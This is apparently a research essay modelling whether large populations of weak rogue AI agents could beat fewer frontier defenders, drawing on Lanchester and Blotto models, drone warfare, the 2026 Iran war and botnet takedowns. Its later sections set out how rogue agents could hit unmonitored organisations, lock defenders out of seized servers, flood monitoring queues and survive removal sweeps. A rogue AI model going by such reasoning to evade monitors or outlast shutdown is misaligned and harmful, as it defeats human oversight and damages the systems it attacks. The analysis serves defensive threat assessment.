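The outcome depends heavily on concentration. Based on the published attack and durability values, a lone rat would need about 18 minutes to bring down a bear, while a bear kills nine or ten rats a second, so the effectiveness ratio is roughly 10,000. Under the square law, the rats would break even at about 100 per bear, and the puzzle has more than 3,000 per bear. Under the linear law, they would need about 10,000 per bear, so the bears would win if they kept killing at the same rate.

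Vanlyssel and Anwar acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the swarm. The ground is flat and has no chokepoints, the animals never tire or lose their nerve, trampling has little effect, and each species follows a fixed pattern of behaviour. The simulation therefore shows what a crowd can do once it can concentrate, but it provides little evidence of how often real crowds can concentrate. Among the vervet monkeys in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size*, larger groups were more spread out, and more spread-out groups were less likely to win encounters.

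### Many fronts: the Colonel Blotto game

Narrow ground keeps a large force from using its numbers. Many separate fronts can help it use them, because the stronger side can't be strong everywhere. Game theorists study this with the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921. Two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each side's score is the share of battlefields it wins.

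Suppose a defender has 1,000 units, an attacker has 100, and there are 100 battlefields. If the defender puts 10 units on each, an attacker who expects this can send 11 units to each of nine battlefields and win all nine. The defender does better by being unpredictable. In *The Colonel Blotto game*, Roberson (2006) worked out the best play for both sides when their forces are unequal and there are at least three battlefields.

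In this example, the defender sends each battlefield a random number of units from 0 to 20, with every amount equally likely. The attacker abandons 90 battlefields and sends a random amount between 0 and 20 to each of the other ten. On average it wins five of those ten. Against this defender, each unit the attacker sends to a battlefield adds a twentieth to the chance of winning it, so the attacker's 100 units win five battlefields on average however it spreads them, as long as no battlefield gets more than 20.

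More generally, a weaker side with a fraction s of the stronger side's resources wins on average a share s/2 of the n battlefields, as long as s is at least 2/n. With fewer battlefields the share shrinks, and it is zero if s is 1/n or less, because the stronger side can then match the weaker side's entire force on every battlefield. The table shows the result for a side with a tenth of its opponent's resources.

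| Battlefields | Average number the weaker side wins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 4.4% |
| 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

Beyond 20 battlefields, adding more doesn't increase the share of them that the weaker side wins, but it does increase the number. This helps the weaker side little if it wants to control most of the battlefields, but a lot if it only wants to do damage, because 500 successful attacks can do a hundred times as much harm as five.

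If one defender counts for as much as 100 rogue agents, the 60,000 rogue agents in the earlier example have a fifth of the resources of the 3,000 defenders. Under the linear law, the rogue agents would lose a single large battle. If the fighting were instead spread over 1,000 equally valuable fronts, they could expect to win about 100 of them.

Roberson's solution assumes that both sides can divide their forces as finely as they like. Strong agents are harder to divide, because 3,000 of them can be present on at most 3,000 fronts at a time, however capable each one is. RAND's *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* compared a force of many small units with a more monolithic one and found that the small units can exploit gaps in their opponent's coverage. The force of small units could also tolerate a higher rate of random failures when the total force was small.

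### Barriers and neglected systems in computer networks

*An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) lists network security among the applications of Blotto games. The comparison between network barriers and terrain is looser, but it helps show where extra copies would be useful.

Several common security measures reduce the advantage of numbers. Authentication requires a password or cryptographic key before a system will respond, and 10,000 copies without the key are hardly closer to getting in than one. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given time. If an account accepts only ten wrong passwords an hour, 60,000 copies get ten guesses an hour between them. Isolation divides a system into compartments, so an agent that takes over one machine has to get through another barrier to reach the next.

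These barriers can limit the advantage of numbers more than a tunnel does. When total attempts are capped, copies beyond the first few add nothing, and the numbers exponent is close to zero. Ability still matters, because a stronger model may choose its ten guesses better.

A barrier restricts only the attacks that go through it. If it limits guesses per network address rather than per account, an attacker with a thousand addresses can make a thousand times as many guesses. Attackers can also download much of the software that protects systems and look for flaws in it on their own machines, where no limit applies and every copy of an agent can contribute. If one copy finds a usable flaw, all the others can use it to get through the barrier.

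Many copies of an agent can attack a service at the same time if it answers any request from anyone. A flood of traffic is the simplest example. Twenty copies that have already broken into a company's network can also keep twenty separate ways back in, so a defender who closes one still has nineteen to find.

Attackers on the internet can also work on many fronts. Thousands of small firms, schools and clinics run their own systems, often with outdated software and no one monitoring them. The effectiveness ratio hardly matters when no defender is present. A weak agent only has to exploit a known flaw to succeed, and 60,000 agents can try 60,000 organisations at once.

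Attackers can also choose their targets. The swordsmen in the game had to pass between the barriers to reach the knights, but a rogue agent that meets strong authentication can try another organisation. Barriers at a few organisations may therefore mostly move attacks elsewhere. To reduce the total number of attacks, defenders would have to put barriers around most of the targets worth attacking.

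Rogue agents can also restrict access to a server they have taken over by repairing the flaw they used, changing the passwords and refusing outside connections. Defenders who want to remove them must then get past these protections, and if the protections rely on sound cryptography, even a much more capable model may gain little by attacking them. Often, though, the company that hosts the server can switch it off.

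### Copying the stronger model to every front

In the Colonel Blotto game, a unit placed on one battlefield cannot be used on another. Defenders who hold a frontier model, however, can start more copies of it to cover more fronts. If they ran one copy at each of 10,000 organisations, the rogue agents would face a stronger opponent at every one, and having many fronts would help them much less.

Compute limits the number of defending agents, but perhaps not very tightly. Epoch AI's estimate allows for tens of millions of frontier agents, although most of the chips will be used for other work. Access is probably a greater obstacle. Each organisation has to install the defending agent, pay for it and trust it with control of its systems, whereas rogue agents don't need anyone's permission. Many systems are neglected because nobody does this kind of work for them.

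A repair for a common software flaw can also be copied with very little compute, so one repair can protect every organisation that uses the software. In the Blotto game, by contrast, a unit can fight on only one battlefield. An attacker who finds the flaw first can likewise attack all of those organisations. The outcome then depends more on who finds the flaw first and how quickly the organisations install the repair than on how many agent copies each side has.

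Computer systems also often depend on one another, unlike the battlefields in Blotto. A password stolen from one supplier may open the systems of all its customers, so losing a poorly defended system can weaken a well defended one.

Each commander in the game chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. Defending agents could instead wait in reserve and go to whichever organisation reports an attack, so a few thousand might cover far more organisations than they could guard permanently. This requires the organisation to notice the attack and to have already given the defenders access, and a clinic with outdated software and no monitoring may do neither.

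## Cheap drones against costly weapons

An air defence can shoot down nearly every attacking drone and still be losing, because each missile or other interceptor it fires may take a factory months to replace. Lanchester's equations don't account for this depletion because they count only the units that each side destroys. The wars in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf show what happens when one side sends many cheap weapons against a defence that relies on costly ones.

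### What it costs to stop one drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop one attacking unit, divided by the unit's cost. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) gives prices from the Red Sea, where Yemen's Houthi movement attacked merchant ships and the US Navy tried to protect them. A Houthi drone cost between $2,000 and $20,000, and the Navy's SM-3 interceptor costs more than $15 million. If one SM-3 destroys one $20,000 drone, the ratio is more than 750.

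That example probably overstates the problem. The SM-3 is designed to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, and ships normally fire cheaper missiles at drones. A $2 million interceptor, which is closer in price to those cheaper missiles, gives a ratio of 100. Misses raise the ratio. If an interceptor costs c and hits with probability p, and the drone costs a, the ratio is c / (p × a), so a $2 million missile that hits half the time gives a ratio of 200.

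A defender may be right to spend $4 million to save a warship. The cost ratio matters in a long campaign, where the defender runs out of money first if that ratio is larger than its budget divided by the attacker's. Davis puts the Houthis' whole strike budget at no more than about $30 million, the price of two interceptors, compared with about $5 billion that the US military spent in a year. Both sides can afford this for a long time. The Houthis collect $180 million a month in "protection fees" by a UN estimate, enough to buy 9,000 drones each month at the highest price.

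A defender can also run out of interceptors long before it runs out of money. According to Davis, the US Navy once fired a year's production of SM-3s in an hour. If a defender has S interceptors, fires u a month and receives m new ones a month, the stock lasts S / (u − m) months. With 2,000 in stock, 500 fired and 50 delivered, that is about four and a half months. Doubling production to 100 a month extends this only to five months, so in a short war the defender relies almost entirely on the interceptors it had stored beforehand.

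### The salvo model

The cost-exchange ratio describes gradual attrition, but attackers can also send more weapons at once than the defence can shoot at. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, modelled this mathematically for warships that fire missiles at each other. He introduced the model in his book *Fleet Tactics* (1986) and developed it in a technical report, *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992), and in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995).

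In Lanchester's gun battles, each shot does a little damage and the firing never stops. Missiles arrive in pulses, called salvos, a single hit can cripple a ship, and the defender can shoot them down on the way. Suppose an attacker has A ships that each fire s accurate missiles, and a defender has B ships that can each stop d missiles. It takes w hits to put one defending ship out of action, a number that Hughes called staying power. One salvo then costs the defender

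ships lost = (sA − dB) / w

The result cannot fall below zero or rise above B. A second equation of the same form gives the attacker's losses from the return salvo.

Suppose ten defending ships can each stop six missiles, and each can survive one hit but not two:

| Missiles fired | Missiles stopped | Hits | Ships out of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 60 | 10 | 5 |
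| 80 | 60 | 20 | 10 |

The first 60 missiles only use up interceptors. Every missile after that hits, and 20 more destroy the whole fleet. Saturation is the point at which attackers arrive faster than the defence can stop them, so the rest get through. Near that point, firing a third more missiles changes the result from no damage to the loss of the whole fleet.

An attacker who can launch only 40 missiles at a time can still win by repeating the attack. If the ten ships carry 200 interceptors in total, five salvos of 40 use them all up, and 20 missiles from the sixth finish off the ships. That takes 220 missiles. A single salvo of 80 would do the same with nearly two thirds fewer, but only if the attacker can prepare that many launches at once.

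Hughes concluded that numerical superiority is the most consistently useful advantage a force can have. A force with half as many ships needs twice the striking power, twice the defensive power and twice the staying power to match its opponent. For example, suppose 20 ships each fire three missiles, stop two incoming ones and are put out of action by two hits. The ten ships opposing them each fire six, stop four and are put out of action by four hits. Each side fires 60 missiles, stops 40 and loses half its ships. If the ten ships were better only in firing twice as many missiles, the smaller fleet would lose all its ships and the larger one half.

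Numbers aren't always decisive, however. Hughes warned that results become unstable when striking power is large compared with the ability to survive. If ten ships face five, and each ship fires eight missiles, stops two and is put out of action by two hits, the side that finds the other and fires first wins. When the five fire first, 20 of their 40 missiles get through, enough to put all ten opponents out of action. When the ten fire first, they destroy all five. Davis reports that Hughes had set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships, but found the opposite.

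The model is useful for thinking about the parts of a battle but poor at predicting the result. Hughes cites a 1990 thesis by T. R. Beall, who reproduced historical naval battles with simple equations, but only by putting in the hit rates, surprises and target choices recorded afterwards. Real defences also miss some of what they shoot at. If a defence can engage 200 drones a day and stops 94% of those, 12 get through when the attacker sends 200. When the attacker sends 300, 112 get through, which is about nine times as many hits from 50% more drones.

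### The RAND study of quantity and quality

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Burdette et al. (2026), examines whether AI will favour larger or better forces. It recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in operations that rely on mass, deception, resilience against cyberattack, or letting local units decide how to carry out their orders. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes the calculation behind the advice on mass.

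The RAND researchers start from the Me 262, the German jet fighter of the Second World War, which had a lethality advantage of about nine to one over the American P-51 Mustang, a propeller plane. Under the square law, three Mustangs per jet would have cancelled that advantage. The researchers suggest that nine to one is probably about as large an edge as any country can get over a sophisticated rival. They estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would. An aircraft without a pilot needs no life support, ejection seat or training flights, and its owner can store it for years like a missile.

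If three weak aircraft match one strong one and each costs 1/4.7 as much, the three cost 64% as much as the strong one. In the past, a country that chose numbers over quality had to spend more overall to make up for worse equipment, but with robots it could spend less. The 950 cheap aircraft that beat 300 superior ones in the report's example would cost about as much as 202 of the superior ones.

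The conclusion depends heavily on the square law. Cheap units are the better purchase when the price ratio exceeds the break-even ratio E^(1/α), where E is the effectiveness ratio and α is the numbers exponent. When E is 9, a price ratio of 4.7 is enough only if α is above about 1.4. Under the linear law, matching one strong aircraft takes nine cheap ones, which together cost 1.9 times as much. With Hartley's average exponent of 0.7, it takes about 23, which cost nearly five times as much. Horwood, MacKay and Price's finding that air combat does not follow the square law therefore seriously weakens the argument.

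The two estimates also come from different pairs of aircraft, a jet against a Mustang for the 9 and a robot against a J-20 for the 4.7. If a J-20 were 25 times as effective as the robot, robots bought for the same money would lose even under the square law, since 4.7² is about 22. Nobody has measured the J-20's effectiveness relative to the robot in combat.

### Ukraine and the Red Sea

Evidence from Ukraine is strongest on price. According to Davis, Ukraine can make four million drones a year, and one Ukrainian firm makes more than 30,000 a month. All American factories together make 50,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month. Many of the drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. One Javelin, an American guided anti-tank missile, costs as much as 130 or more FPV drones. Even if only one in ten of those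 drones succeeds, that is 13 successes.

In this calculation, the total effect grows in proportion to the number of drones, because each drone attacks on its own. Concentrating drones on one target gives a further advantage. Davis calculates that one FPV pilot can send six drones in turn against an approaching tank before the tank's gun is in range, so the tank has to survive all six. According to one report, such drones cause half of Russia's losses of modern T-90 tanks.

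Neither side keeps an advantage for long. When one side jams the radio link to the other's drones, the other usually finds a way around the jamming in less than 12 weeks, such as changing the frequency or guiding the drones through a long fibre-optic cable. A drone type that worked last season may hit almost nothing this season, so any estimate of the cost per hit is only valid for a few months.

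The Houthis did serious damage in the Red Sea without having to defeat the US Navy. Davis estimates that their attacks added $200 billion to world shipping costs, and finds that the $5 billion the US spent that year did not measurably reduce that figure. Many shipowners avoided the area rather than rely on the defence.

### The 2026 war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, has unusually full figures because the United Arab Emirates published daily counts of what Iran launched at it. About half of Iran's strikes on the Gulf states were aimed at the UAE. *UAE's air defences successfully intercept 9 ballistic missiles, 6 cruise missiles* (2026), from the state news agency WAM, reports that in the first three days the defences detected 689 drones and intercepted 645, or 94%. They destroyed 161 of 174 ballistic missiles, and the other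 13 fell into the sea.

Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*, reports the running totals for the next day, Janes (2026), a defence publisher, those for 31 March, and Tel Aviv University's Elrom Center those up to the ceasefire on 8 April, by which time the Emirates had intercepted 2,256 drones, 537 ballistic missiles and 26 cruise missiles. The differences between these totals show how the pace changed:

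| Period in 2026 | Drones per day | Ballistic missiles per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 3 March | 203 | 47 |
| 4 to 31 March | 42 | 9 |
| 1 to 8 April | 35 | 13 |

The first row counts weapons the defences detected, while the others count those they engaged or intercepted. This slightly exaggerates the fall, which is still large. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026) attributes the fall to American and Israeli strikes, which degraded Iran's ability to attack. But the fall came early. Janes reported that Iran launched 137 ballistic missiles at the Emirates on the first day, with no apparent further reduction after the third. Iran may also have held weapons back for a longer war, and the counts can't separate the two explanations.

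On these figures, Iran never saturated the Emirates' defence as a whole, even at 200 drones a day. The government had reasons to report high interception rates, but by its own account 44 drones got through in three days. The cost was more worrying. If the defenders had fired a $2 million missile at each of the 2,256 drones, they would have spent $4.5 billion to stop about $45 million worth of drones, at $20,000 each. Fighter aircraft, guns and cheaper missiles can reduce that cost, but stopping ballistic missiles still requires the best interceptors.

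At the end of July, ABC News reported a think tank's estimate that the US stockpile of interceptors for Patriot, the main American air defence system on land, had fallen by some 65% (*US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates*, 2026). Renewed fighting that month had used up more interceptors (Finley, *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*, 2026). By September, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the war had cost the US military about $38 billion and two thirds of its interceptors (Oliverio, *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors*, 2026). An opponent that started a second war in the autumn would have faced a defence with a third of its former interceptor stock.

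### Defenders copy the cheap method

Defenders have responded with cheap weapons of their own. In Ukraine, they use small interceptor drones that cost roughly $1,000 to $5,000 each, some of which crash into the attacking drone. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping a $20,000 drone costs $6,000 on average, a cost-exchange ratio of 0.3.

Cheap interceptors also make a defense harder to saturate, since the defender can afford thousands of them. The defender still needs costly interceptors such as Patriots, because a small drone can't stop a ballistic missile, but it can save them for those missiles.

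Armed forces can be slow to adopt cheap weapons in large numbers. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) traces the term "affordable mass" to 2021, and the US Air Force adopted it in 2023. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), which uses autonomous drones as its case study, still listed eight bottlenecks. According to Davis, American industry has historically built interceptors that cost about twice as much as the missiles they stop, which was tolerable against expensive missiles but is ruinous against cheap drones.

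The stronger side can also attack with large numbers of cheap weapons. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of expendable unmanned systems could help the United States deter or defeat a major power that has more forces. If both sides buy cheap weapons, the advantage goes to whichever side can build and replace them faster, which may not be the side that was originally weaker.

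### The case against cheap mass

Several analysts doubt that cheap drones decide wars. Davis, who disagrees, cites two of them. Stephen Biddle expects no transformational change in American strategy from the lessons of Ukraine, and Stacie Pettyjohn described the effect of drones there as evolutionary. On this view, drones make movement more dangerous and defence more expensive, as machine guns and artillery did before them, but armies still win by combining different kinds of forces skilfully.

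Davis concedes much of this. Few drones could lift a 155-millimetre shell, and none matches the destructive force of massed artillery. To take a position, an army still has to gather soldiers in one place and then disperse them before the enemy's drones arrive. More drones also require more people to repair, load and operate them, so an army can't simply replace soldiers with machines.

*Quality Has a Quality All Its Own*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, argues that costly weapons have value that kills per dollar doesn't capture. Part of that value is "virtual attrition", the strength an enemy loses without any of its units being destroyed. For instance, if a long-range missile forces enemy aircraft to stay farther away, they fly fewer missions, even if nobody ever fires it.

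The Iran war fits the sceptics' view fairly well. Iran sent thousands of weapons at the Emirates and reduced American missile stocks, but it did not break the defence. In August, ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) reported that analysts still thought the United States could escalate to full-scale war. The Red Sea campaign fits less well, because the Houthis aimed to make shipping costly and succeeded. Whether cheap mass works seems to depend mostly on whether the side using it needs to take something or only to make something expensive.

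### What carries over to AI agents

The cost-exchange ratio also applies to agents, with cost measured in compute. The estimates of worldwide chip capacity imply that the chips needed to run one frontier agent could run about twelve weaker agents. If a defender's frontier agent takes an hour to find and stop an intrusion that an attacker's weaker agent spent an hour on, the defender uses twelve times as much compute as the attacker. If it stops twelve such intrusions in that hour, both sides use the same amount. The frontier agent's speed at finding and stopping intruders therefore matters as much as the compute it uses per hour.

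Cheap AI agents can also saturate a defense, as cheap drones can. Suppose that 3,000 defending agents can each examine ten suspicious events an hour, or 30,000 in total. If 60,000 rogue agents each cause one event an hour, half go unexamined, whereas the defenders could examine every event from 25,000 rogue agents. Unlike a missile, an event can wait in a queue, but waiting only helps if the defenders reach it before the intruder has finished. Flooding a system with network traffic is a simpler way to saturate it and requires no skill.

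Defenders can follow Ukraine's approach by using cheap models to sort events and frontier copies only for the difficult ones. They need to rent chips and decide to trust the system, but they don't need to build a factory. Hughes found that poor tactics affect a ship's staying power less than its other features. Similarly, an organisation with good backups and separate compartments can survive several break-ins, even when its defenders make mistakes.

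The largest difference between drones and AI agents is that a drone is gone after one attack, while a copy of a model can try again, so neither side's stock of agents runs down. Secret software flaws are the closest equivalent to ammunition, because each use may expose a flaw, and once defenders have repaired it everywhere, no copy can use it. A population of 60,000 agents with five such flaws may therefore use up all five while every agent can still run.

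A software fix works against every attacker at once, and air defence has no equivalent. The RAND researchers, who favour mass in air warfare, expect AI to help defenders of computer networks if it lets programmers remove flaws before release. They add that the defenders' AI systems may become targets, and an attacker who takes over the agent that monitors a network gets access to everything it watches.

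Drones also fail more independently of one another than copies of a model do. Michael Armstrong of Brock University compared a version of the salvo model that includes chance with simulations of 486 scenarios. The model was generally very accurate, but less so when missiles tended to hit or miss together. Suppose 60,000 copies each have a 1% chance of breaking into a system. If their attempts are independent, about 600 will succeed, but if they all rely on the same trick, there is a 1% chance that all of them succeed and a 99% chance that none does.

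## Botnets against central defenders

Unlike a drone that can attack only once, a hijacked security camera can attack every day for years without its owner noticing. In a botnet, each hijacked device, or bot, runs a copy of the same program and takes orders over the internet, usually from a command server run by the botnet's operator. The largest botnets consist mostly of routers, cameras and cheap television boxes, which are among the weakest machines online. Botnets show how far numbers can make up for weakness, and what happens when a stronger side tries to remove a large number of copies.

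### How a flood overwhelms a server

Botnet operators often use their bots for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which the bots send a target more traffic than it can handle. Suppose a server's connection carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and its real visitors use a tenth of that. If 1,000 bots each send 10 megabits (10 million bits) of junk per second, the connection receives about ten times the traffic it can carry. It drops junk and real requests alike, so only about one in ten of the visitors' requests gets through, and a page that needs dozens of successful exchanges never loads. Even if the server is far more powerful than any of the bots, it can't answer requests that don't reach it.

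A flood can also exhaust the server itself by making it open connections or prepare pages for visitors who don't exist. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* that a service can fail while its connection still has room, and exhausting the server is one way this can happen.

When a botnet attacks through traffic volume alone, the damage depends on the total traffic that arrives, which at a given rate per device is proportional to the number of devices. One device that sends 10 megabits per second does as much damage as ten that each send 1 megabit per second.

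### Mirai, 2016

Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. Each infected device searched the internet for others and tried to log in with common factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, found that Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The botnet then held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. It rose briefly to 600,000 in November, when a new variant exploited a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by February 2017.

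On 21 September 2016, the Mirai botnet sent 623 gigabits of traffic per second at journalist Brian Krebs's blog, Krebs on Security. The attack was 35 times the size of the average attack on the site and knocked it offline for a time. If the whole botnet took part, each device sent only two or three megabits per second, less than a typical video call with several people. A month later, Mirai attacked Dyn, a company that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter all became hard to reach, although nobody had attacked them directly. The researchers think the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and hit Dyn's other customers by accident.

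The same botnets achieved much less when their operators spread them thinly. Some attacks targeted huge blocks of internet addresses, and one tried to flood the entire internet. The researchers judged that these attacks probably had little effect because there were far more addresses than bots.

Many copies act as a single opponent only if something keeps them on the same side, and the 600,000 devices infected with Mirai did not act as one force. After Mirai's author published its code, competing operators built their own versions, and the researchers counted 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. Mirai deleted rival programs from the devices it took over, and Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 command servers the researchers identified.

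### The record floods of 2025

The largest floods have since grown about fiftyfold. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that a flood of 6.3 terabits (6,300 gigabits) per second hit the same blog in May 2025, ten times the size of the Mirai attack. Later that year, a botnet called Aisuru reached 29.7 terabits per second. According to The Hacker News (2025), that attack lasted 69 seconds, and Aisuru had an estimated one to four million devices. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of the web, blocked the flood automatically and didn't name the target.

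In the last quarter of 2025, Cloudflare also absorbed a 31.4-terabit-per-second attack on itself and its customers by the Aisuru botnet and its offshoot Kimwolf. PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026) quotes Cloudflare calling it the largest attack publicly disclosed at that point.

Aisuru had more devices than Mirai, and each sent several times as much traffic. Dividing Aisuru's 29.7 terabits per second by its one to four million devices gives 7 to 30 megabits per second each. These floods therefore grew partly because home internet connections improved, which required no effort from the operators.

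### Why large defenders absorb floods and small targets do not

A large defender can split up the traffic that millions of bots send to one target. Cloudflare has equipment in more than 330 cities, all using the same internet addresses, so traffic from an infected camera in Vietnam usually goes to a nearby site and never reaches the customer's server in Frankfurt. CyberInsider reported that the 29.7-terabit flood came from 113 countries. Spread evenly over 330 cities, it would amount to 90 gigabits per second in each.

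Each site then discards the junk traffic close to where it entered. This has to happen automatically because most attacks are short. Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million attacks on its network in the third quarter of the year, or about 8,200 an hour, and 96% of them ended within ten minutes. Some of the record floods lasted 35 seconds. A company that looks for protection only after an attack begins is usually too late.

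Cloudflare puts its total capacity at 500 terabits per second, about 16 times the record flood, although that capacity also has to carry ordinary traffic. Cloudflare can use it to defend whichever customer is under attack, so a small blog behind Cloudflare is about as hard to flood as a bank. A server outside such a network has only its own connection. Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026 gives the approximate size of flood that different targets can withstand. The table adds the number of bots needed if each sends 10 megabits per second, and a row for Cloudflare's whole network.

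| Flood | What it can overwhelm | Bots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | A single server or website | 10 |
| 100 gigabits per second | Most unprotected data centres | 10,000 |
| 1 terabit per second | Strains even major internet infrastructure | 100,000 |
| 500 terabits per second | Cloudflare's total capacity | 50 million |

Ten hijacked cameras can shut down an unprotected website, but a botnet ten times the size of the Aisuru botnet would struggle to fill Cloudflare's network. Most attackers go after small targets, or at least use small floods. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of attacks stayed below 1 gigabit per second.

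A defender's total capacity can exaggerate its safety because traffic doesn't arrive evenly. In the second quarter of 2026, Brazil alone was the source of 21.4% of the attack requests that Cloudflare blocked, so sites there need much more spare capacity than average. Other defenders have much less spare capacity than Cloudflare. In *Netscout doubles DDoS defense capacity to counter AI-driven botnets*, Kerner (2026) reported in July that the security company Netscout was doubling its filtering capacity to 33 terabits per second, barely more than the record flood. Akamai, which sells similar protection, warns that the largest botnets can overwhelm even high-capacity services. Filtering also gets harder as junk traffic looks more like real visitors, because a strict filter turns away customers as well.

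Still, large defenders have far more bandwidth than the botnets attacking them, contrary to the usual picture of many small attackers overwhelming a central target. They withstand flood attacks because bandwidth decides the outcome and they can use theirs wherever the attack lands.

### What happens when defenders take a botnet down

Police and security companies usually attack a botnet through its command servers. Seizing or blocking those servers cuts off the orders but leaves the devices infected. Cleaning the devices is a separate job, and often nobody does it.

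Cleaning infected computers can take a long time, as it did with Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Each infected computer tried to contact 250 web addresses a day, generated by a fixed rule. Defenders learned the rule and registered or blocked the addresses before the attackers could use them. They had largely cut off the botnet by early 2009, but two small errors in March let the attackers update some of the machines. Those machines began selling fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought.

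Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, measured how quickly Conficker infections disappeared, using records of the infected machines' attempts to make contact. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, which leaves half after about 18 months. Nearly a million computers were still infected six years after the attackers lost control. Dark Reading's *Conficker Dead* (2010) put the number at well over six million that year, so owners had cleaned or replaced roughly five in six, although the two counts may use different methods. Several countries had set up national centres to notify and help owners, but infections fell no faster there than elsewhere.

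The defenders knew how to remove Conficker, and Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw before the worm was detected. But the defenders lacked the attention of the machines' owners and of internet providers, which may have seen little reason to pay for cleaning up a harmless botnet. A more capable AI model might write better notices, but it would still need the attention of owners and providers unless it had permission to make the repairs itself.

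Police responded more thoroughly to Emotet, a botnet that spread through email attachments and whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its servers, several hundred of them according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), and redirected the infected machines to police servers. On 25 April, they used that connection to uninstall the program everywhere. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021) describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet, but Emotet was back by November, installed by another botnet, TrickBot, on computers it already controlled. The new Emotet was small at first. The police had removed all the copies of the program, but they had not stopped the people who could make more.

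The largest recent operation was in March 2026. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) announced the seizure of servers and web domains belonging to Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The announcement does not include the number of devices cleaned. In August, CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* reported that a newer version of Kimwolf was running, although police had arrested an alleged operator in May. It was unclear whether the same people ran the newer version.

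| Botnet | Size | Action | Share cleaned | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Over 6 million in 2010 | Defenders blocked its control from early 2009 | About five in six by 2014 | No |
| Emotet | Several hundred servers; number of victims not given | Police took over servers in January 2021 | Nearly all, within three months | Yes, after ten months |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf and two others | Over 3 million in March 2026 | Police seized servers and domains | Not reported | A version of Kimwolf was active in August 2026 |

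It is hard to tell how much the 2026 operation reduced attacks. Cloudflare counted 130 floods above 1 terabit per second in the first quarter, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. The company suggests that police action may explain the third-quarter fall, but if so, the effect took months to appear. The sixfold rise came just after the seizures, when attackers were relying more on tricking public servers into sending traffic to the victim, which takes fewer bots.

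Other operators also replace botnets that are taken down, as long as millions of devices stay poorly protected. After another botnet, RapperBot, was disrupted in August 2025, Aisuru grew from about 50,000 to 200,000 daily active bots within weeks, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets*. Defenders have reduced the number of infected devices in a few places. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Mirai infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 80% to 90% on two other large networks, which suggests that those companies took action themselves.

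### Numbers as insurance against removal

Emotet's return shows why a botnet, or a rogue population, may need only a few survivors. Suppose the defenders carry out a sweep, meaning that they search everywhere and remove whatever they find. If each copy survives with probability s, it is removed with probability 1 − s. If the copies' fates are independent, the defenders remove all n of them with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one survives is

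1 − (1 − s)^n

| Copies | Sweep misses 1 in 100 | Sweep misses 1 in 1,000 | Sweep misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 60,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 99.8% |

If each copy independently has a small probability s of surviving a sweep, a botnet needs about 3/s copies for a 95% chance that at least one survives. A sweep with a 99.99% chance of catching each copy would almost certainly miss at least one of 60,000.

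Large numbers offer less protection against repeated sweeps. A copy that survives each sweep with probability 0.1 survives five with probability 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If 60,000 copies can't replace their losses, the chance that any remain is 99.8% after four sweeps, 45% after five and 6% after six. Starting with ten times as many copies would let the population last only one more sweep at the same odds. Numbers provide lasting protection only if the survivors can multiply again before the defenders return, which requires computers to run on.

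### When one signature finds every copy

The formula assumes that the defenders could find one copy and miss another. If all the copies are identical, a signature, meaning a recognisable feature that defenders can search for, may find all of them at once. Let c be the probability that the defenders have such a signature and can remove everything that matches it. The chance that at least one copy survives is then

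(1 − c) × [1 − (1 − s)^n]

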